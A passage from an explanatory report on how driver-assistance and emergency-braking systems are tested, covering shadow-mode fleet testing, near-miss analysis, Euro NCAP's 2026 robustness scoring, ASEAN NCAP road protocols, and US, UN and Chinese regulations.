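Carmakers can avoid much of the reality gap by testing new software in cars that people are already driving. In silent testing, often called shadow mode, the new version receives the same sensor data as the active one and computes driving commands, but these never reach the brakes or steering. The car records moments when the commands differ from what the driver does and sends the recordings to the carmaker.

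If the software would have braked hard while the driver carried on safely, it may brake needlessly. If the driver braked hard and the software would not have, it may have missed a hazard. Engineers review the recordings because the driver may have been wrong instead. Since the scenarios come from everyday driving, the rain and pedestrians are real, and situations occur as often as they do in ordinary driving, at least for the people who own these cars.

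Silent testing is particularly good at finding needless braking, because it can happen on any kilometre of driving. If 100,000 cars each cover 40 kilometres a day, together they drive 4 million. By the rule of three, 3 million kilometres without needless braking would put its rate below about one per million kilometres.

Hazards are harder to find when neither the driver nor the software notices them, because the car may record nothing even if a cyclist passes a few centimetres away. Silent testing is also open-loop, meaning the new software doesn't control the car, so engineers still have to calculate whether it would have stopped the car in time. And because drivers don't know the new version is running, the test can't show whether they would come to trust it and stop watching the road.

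Carmakers can also search the recordings for near misses, whether or not new software is running. They might look for a short time to collision, or for a short gap between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so patterns show up sooner. But near-miss counts can be a poor guide to crash counts. Suppose one near miss in 1,000 leads to a crash on dry roads and one in 100 on ice. A fleet with 10,000 near misses on dry roads and 2,000 on ice would have 10 crashes on dry roads and 20 on ice, so an engineer who ranked the two by near misses would wrongly put dry roads first.

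### Weaknesses the methods share

Any method that calculates a failure rate by weighting scenarios requires an estimate of how common each one is, and these estimates are least reliable for rare events. In the importance-sampling example, the tester assumed that a pedestrian runs out on a wet night in one of every 100,000 scenarios. If this figure came from four cases in 400,000 recorded scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency would run from about 0.3 to 2.6 per 100,000. The estimated failure rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, and running more simulations wouldn't reduce this error.

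Learned traffic models have the same difficulty. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a neural network that reproduced normal driving accurately but not dangerous situations, because its training data contained so few. On its own, the network produced far too many crashes, so the researchers added a mechanism that detects potential conflicts and lets only some of them proceed. The overall crash rate can then match reality even if some kinds of crash happen for unrealistic reasons.

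Searches exploit faults in the simulator. If the virtual camera produces strange images in one place, it is easy to make the software fail there, so the algorithm will keep returning to it. Repeating the failures on a track, as Fremont and colleagues did, can expose these false alarms, but it can't reveal real failures that don't occur in the simulator.

Generated scenes tend to have the same gaps as the data used to train the generator. A network trained on few examples of wheelchair users will seldom generate one, and may draw the wheelchair badly when it does. If a carmaker trains both its assistant and its scene generator on the same recordings, the generator will tend to leave out the situations the assistant is least prepared for. A realism score based on recorded driving can make this worse, because it may reject a rare but real event as implausible. Test engineers therefore need some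 scenarios from other sources, such as other companies' crash reports or staged tests with people the recordings rarely include.

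## How official ratings and regulations are widening their tests

Carmakers can choose whether to use the methods above, but they can't ignore official tests. Consumer ratings such as Euro NCAP award points and stars, so a car that does badly may lose buyers. Regulations set the minimum a car must meet before it can go on sale. Both have relied heavily on fixed scenarios on a track, but some ratings and regulations now add varied conditions, public roads and data from carmakers.

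### Euro NCAP's 2026 scoring

Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has scored each car from 0 to 100 in four areas, including crash avoidance. Frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 crash avoidance points, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. Palao and colleagues explain how Euro NCAP divides the points for frontal collisions and lane departure.

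| Part of the test | Share of the points | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Standard range | About 80% | The basic level of performance expected in each scenario |
| Extended range | About 10% | Harder versions, such as higher speeds or a smaller overlap between the vehicles |
| Robustness layers | About 10% | Small realistic changes, such as a faster pedestrian, clutter or glare |

In one frontal scenario, the car follows another that suddenly brakes. This test used to have four cases, which combined two following distances with two rates of braking, all with the same combination of speeds and the same point of impact. It now has eleven speed combinations and seven points of impact, which would make 77 cases if every pairing were tested, before a laboratory adds a robustness layer.

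These variables change what the assistant has to do. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 12 metres apart. If the car in front brakes at 2 m/s² and the assistant does nothing, they collide after about 3.5 seconds. At 6 m/s², they collide after 2 seconds. If the point of impact is near the edge of the bumper, the assistant also has to work out whether the car ahead is in its path. Tuning the braking to the four old cases would now help a developer much less.

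The new robustness layers still carry little weight. A car that failed all of them in frontal collisions would lose only about 6 of the 100 crash-avoidance points. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that such a car could still earn a moderate to good overall rating, and they expect later versions to give robustness more weight. A car must also earn at least half of the standard-range points in a scenario before its robustness in that scenario counts, so strong robustness can't make up for poor performance in the basic tests.

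The 80%, 10% and 10% are incentives for carmakers, not estimates of exposure. A car that scores 90% will not necessarily avoid 90% of crashes.

### What laboratories check and what carmakers report

Euro NCAP checks some robustness layers on the track and accepts carmakers' own evidence for most of the others.

The control layers change the other road user's speed, acceleration, starting position or direction. One also removes the robots that normally steer the tested car or hold its speed. For these layers, the carmaker first predicts how the car will perform, either by running simulations or by simply stating its own claim. The laboratory then picks one layer at random for each scenario and adds it to a random selection of standard-range tests. The car has to do at least as well as the carmaker predicted for the nearest standard case. If it doesn't, it fails that layer for the scenario,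 and the laboratory runs the remaining tests without that layer.

Checking one layer per scenario reduces the number of test runs but can miss a weakness. If five layers apply to a scenario and the car handles one of them badly, the laboratory will pick a different one four times out of five. If the car has the same weakness in ten scenarios, the chance of missing it every time is only 11%. The method is therefore better at finding a weakness that appears in many scenarios than one that appears in only one.

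Carmakers don't know which layer the laboratory will pick, but they know each layer's settings. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies, for example, an adult who crosses from the near side at 8 km/h. A developer could tune an assistant for pedestrians at 5 and 8 km/h without checking how it responds at 6.5 km/h.

The perception layers cover changes in what the sensors detect. A carmaker has to show only that the function remains available in rain, fog, dirt, ice and low sun, but it has to show how well the function performs in darkness, headlamp glare and clutter. Availability is a much weaker requirement, because an AEB system can stay switched on in heavy rain and still detect pedestrians too late. In the track experiments behind these rules, the systems failed while they were on and working.

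The carmaker supports its claims with data from real driving, and it documents where the data came from, how it analysed them and which conditions they cover. Laboratories don't routinely repeat these tests, although Euro NCAP can ask for track checks of darkness, headlamp glare, clutter and obstructed views. It has no such checks for rain, fog, low sun or the target's appearance, so it leaves these to the carmaker, including the fluorescent clothing that seemed to stop the Honda Accord from braking.

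Data from drives in real rain avoid the fidelity error of a simulator or a sprinkler. But the carmaker chooses the drives, and leaving out the worst ones would reintroduce selection error. Palao and colleagues say the programme is "not fully independent" for these layers and describe the arrangement as transitional. Until Euro NCAP has another source of evidence, buyers have more reason to trust the parts of the score that a laboratory has checked.

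### Why the change is gradual

Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 cars in 2025. Running all 77 versions of the braking-car test once on each car would take at least 9,240 runs. The team of about eight people that tested a Lincoln in California completed around 25 runs in half a day. At that pace, this one scenario would take at least 370 half-days. A professional laboratory would be faster, but it also has many other scenarios to run.

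Repeatability matters as much as cost. If one car is tested in thick fog and the next in thin fog, the difference in their scores may reflect the weather. Euro NCAP therefore started with changes that laboratories can reproduce, such as varying a pedestrian's speed. It also limited some of these changes. In tests with oncoming traffic, for example, moving the point of impact can require the car to recognise another vehicle from very far away, so Euro NCAP kept the time to collision below 3 seconds when the car crosses into the other lane.

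Euro NCAP has so far only widened the ranges in its low-speed tests, such as a car setting off into the path of a motorcycle. It plans to add robustness layers to these tests in 2029. From then on, it also wants carmakers to declare the range of speeds, positions and directions in which an assistant works, so that Euro NCAP can test across that range and add changes in light or weather. Palao and colleagues expect this to require more simulation and testing on real roads. Simulation would make so many combinations practical to test, but Euro NCAP would then have to show that the simulators are accurate.

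The delay gives carmakers time to prepare, which is fair to them but means cars on sale until 2029 face a weaker test. Palao and colleagues also want to learn from the first results, since their early experiments used only four cars.

### Scoring assistants on public roads

Until 2025, Euro NCAP tested speed-limit displays on a route of only 100 km, and often encountered just one set of road markings in each country. The new drives of more than 2,000 km produce thousands of test points. Each car carries extra cameras, radar and lidar, which give the testers an independent record of the actual limits.

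The longer distance makes errors much easier to detect. Suppose a display is wrong at 5% of the places where the speed limit changes. A route with 20 changes has a 36% chance of revealing no errors, while a route with 1,000 would reveal about 50. In its article *Euro NCAP* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council welcomed the on-road checks because speed assistance depends on accurate limits. A separate protocol, Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (2026), covers assistance on motorways and country roads.

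ASEAN NCAP, the rating programme for Southeast Asia, went further in August 2026 with protocols that score Level 2 systems in public traffic. Its *Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving Assistance* sets either a motorway test or a city test, depending on what the car's system can do. The motorway test includes stop-and-go traffic, joining and leaving the motorway, and choosing the right branch of a slip road. The city test consists of roundabouts and junctions.

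A car usually earns full marks for completing a task without help, 60% for warning the driver or asking them to take over in time, and nothing if it fails without warning. When leaving a motorway, for example, "in time" means at least 5 seconds before the exit. Unlike a simple pass rate, the score distinguishes a system that alerts the driver in time from one that fails without warning.

The final rating can also hide the difference between a car that asks its driver to take over and one that fails without warning. A car that made this request in time in every motorway task would score 60%, which counts as "Weak". A car that completed 70% of its attempts at each task and failed the rest without warning would score at least 70% before penalties, which counts as "Adequate". The second car does more of the driving, but its driver has to catch dangerous mistakes without any warning from the car.

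ASEAN NCAP also drops the lowest 10% of results for each task, and always at least one. This keeps an unusual traffic situation from lowering a car's score, but it can also exclude a real failure. If a car joins the motorway ten times and once fails to detect a vehicle beside it, so that the driver has to intervene, it still gets full marks for that task. A car that fails like this in 10% of attempts has a 74% chance of failing no more than once in ten attempts.

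The penalties for other mistakes are small. A driving assistant loses one point for braking or steering unexpectedly, at most three for repeated faults of the same kind, and at most 12 for all penalties together.

ASEAN NCAP's *Test Protocol for Basic Driving Assistance* describes 25 scenarios on a closed track. Seven involve motorcycles, four of them carrying a child, and two involve a cow or a wild boar crossing the road. These scenarios suit the region better than a copy of the European tests would. Two scenarios take place in rain and three at night. In one night test, a car travelling 30 km/h slower than the test car cuts in about 17 metres ahead of it.

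Repeating a test gives more evidence than running it once, but a car passes a scenario if it succeeds in two of three runs, so a pass can still include a collision. An assistant that fails one run in five would pass about 90% of the time.

Before the track tests, a carmaker may add the test road to the car's map or change the conditions under which the system switches on, provided it shows that these changes do not affect safety. This is allowed because some Level 2 functions work only on roads they recognise. The changes also make the car on the track slightly different from the one a customer buys.

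### Three regulations compared

Ratings are voluntary, and even a car with no stars can be legal to sell. The main regulations on driving assistants differ in which assistants they cover and how much testing they require.

| | UN Regulation 171 | FMVSS 127, United States | GB 47955-2026, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants covered | Level 2 systems | AEB and collision warning | Level 2 systems |
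| Evidence | Documents, track and public-road tests | Track tests | Documents, track and public-road tests |
| Main conditions | Normal operation, dealings with the driver, faults | Vehicles ahead; pedestrians by day and in darkness | Motorway and city driving, depending on the system |
| Issued | March 2024, first revised March 2025 | May 2024, amended November 2024 | Approved 27 June 2026 |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Compliance due by 1 September 2029; proposal to move this to 2031 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

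UN Regulation 171 uses the term "driver control assistance system" for a Level 2 system. It provides for supervision of cars already on the road as well as tests before approval.

#### The American standard for emergency braking

FMVSS 127 requires emergency braking and forward collision warning. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car has to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It also has to brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. The standard covers darkness too, which is important given how cars did in AAA's night tests.

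The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule and then challenged it in court in January 2025. Its president had called the decision to keep the rule largely unchanged "disastrous" and argued that it would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The court paused the case in February while the government reviewed the rule.

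On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to give major carmakers until September 2031, and small manufacturers until September 2032, to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate. The original deadline still applies, despite the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, because the delay is only a proposal. The public has 60 days to comment after it is published. NHTSA is also asking for data on needless braking.

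NHTSA attributes the delay to the technology improving less than it expected. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. These results could justify giving engineers more time, but they also show why a test limited to low speeds in daylight would be too easy.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed the deadline extension in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the group as calling it "an unnecessary delay" and asking why the government is meanwhile speeding up the introduction of autonomous vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking.

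NHTSA originally estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. If that is right, a two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths, assuming no carmaker meets the standard early. Some probably will, so the actual number should be lower. Needless braking by rushed systems could also offset part of the rule's benefit.

#### China's standard for Level 2 systems

China already had voluntary standards for Level 2 systems. It decided to make one mandatory because the systems varied widely in ability, their limits were unclear and drivers often had accidents after misusing them, according to an account of work by the national automotive standards committee (全国汽车标准化技术委员会). The standard covers systems that keep to one lane, systems that change lanes when the driver asks, and systems that follow a navigation route, which more than 30% of new cars sold in China in 2026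 have. The committee began work on the standard in 2024. It has more detailed rules on operating conditions and driver monitoring than UN Regulation 171, and adds track scenarios with set procedures and pass conditions.

In September 2025, China's industry ministry published for comment a draft developed by the National Technical Committee of Auto Standardization. The final text may differ, but under the draft a car has one run at each track test. It must avoid contact in most of the collision tests, but in one group it may instead reduce the impact speed to a safe level. The draft also includes drives on public roads and a review of the carmaker's documents.

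In a road test, a car may break a requirement through no fault of its system, such as when another driver leaves it no room. For requirements that the draft words as goals, inspectors can then judge the car by its documents instead. If those documents rely on simulation, the inspectors must also assess whether the simulation is credible.

The draft also requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes above 10 km/h. The system may switch on only if the driver has completed training and is wearing a seat belt, AEB is on, and the data recorder is ready. The recorder would help investigators determine whether the system was steering and braking during a crash, which American crash data often leave unclear.

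### What to do about hazards nobody has listed

All these tests start from hazards that somebody has already thought of. Under ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, developers should also look for hazards that nobody has identified yet. The standard covers harm that occurs without any part breaking, such as when a camera works as designed but the software does not recognise a person in a reflective jacket.

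The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For a known hazardous scenario, the developer can improve the system or restrict the conditions in which it works, and then test the result. The developer has to search for unknown ones, for instance by analysing the sensors' weaknesses, varying test conditions at random and driving long distances on real roads. The aim is to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Nobody can prove that no unknown hazards remain, so the developer needs to decide in advance how much evidence will be enough.

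The Chinese draft also requires a carmaker to list the limits of the operational design domain that its system can detect, such as weather or a tunnel, and to explain how the car warns the driver as it approaches them. For limits that the system cannot detect, the carmaker must explain why missing them is safe. That would be hard to explain for a camera-based system that fails to notice fog, as NHTSA believes happened in the Tesla crashes. But this requirement works only for conditions that the carmaker knows the system might miss.

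### Fixed tests or varied ones

A fixed test treats every carmaker alike, since each can prepare for the same task and repeat it to dispute a result. It also makes ratings from different laboratories easier to compare, and repeating it later can show whether cars have improved, as AAA's night tests did between 2019 and 2025.

Legal certainty is an even stronger argument for a regulation. American carmakers certify their own cars, and a car that does not comply can face a recall. They need to know exactly what NHTSA will measure, because details of the test can decide whether a car passes. For example, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the test with a partly hidden pedestrian, and the agency's 2026 proposal clarifies how far the test speed may differ from the target.

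A fixed test can't show how a car behaves between the tested conditions. Suppose a scenario has 100 possible versions, and a developer tunes an assistant to pass the ten published ones, but it fails 18 of the other 90. The assistant will pass the fixed test every time. If the laboratory instead draws ten of the 100 at random, the assistant has an 88% chance of failing at least one.

Random tests can be unfair. By the same calculation, an assistant with 18 weaknesses still has a 12% chance of passing all ten tests. Two identical cars could get different versions of the tests, and only one might go on sale. That would be hard to defend in court, although a rating programme could reduce the luck involved by running more tests.

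Euro NCAP's method for the control layers avoids part of this problem. The laboratory checks the carmaker's prediction with randomly chosen tests, so a carmaker risks losing points mainly if it has exaggerated its car's performance. This works less well if the car's results vary a lot from run to run, because even an honest prediction can then look wrong.

A regulator could use the same approach by keeping a fixed minimum for approval and later testing cars bought from dealers under other conditions. Palao and colleagues expect fixed tests to become less informative as carmakers use more adaptive AI and update their software more often, because an approval result may no longer describe the car a year later. Random checks after an update could find changes in how the car performs since approval.

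Unannounced conditions make tuning even harder, but carmakers can't verify a result without knowing how the laboratory obtained it. A rating programme could publish the conditions after each round and choose new ones for the next. It would also need to repeat some of the old tests to tell whether cars had improved or the new conditions were easier.
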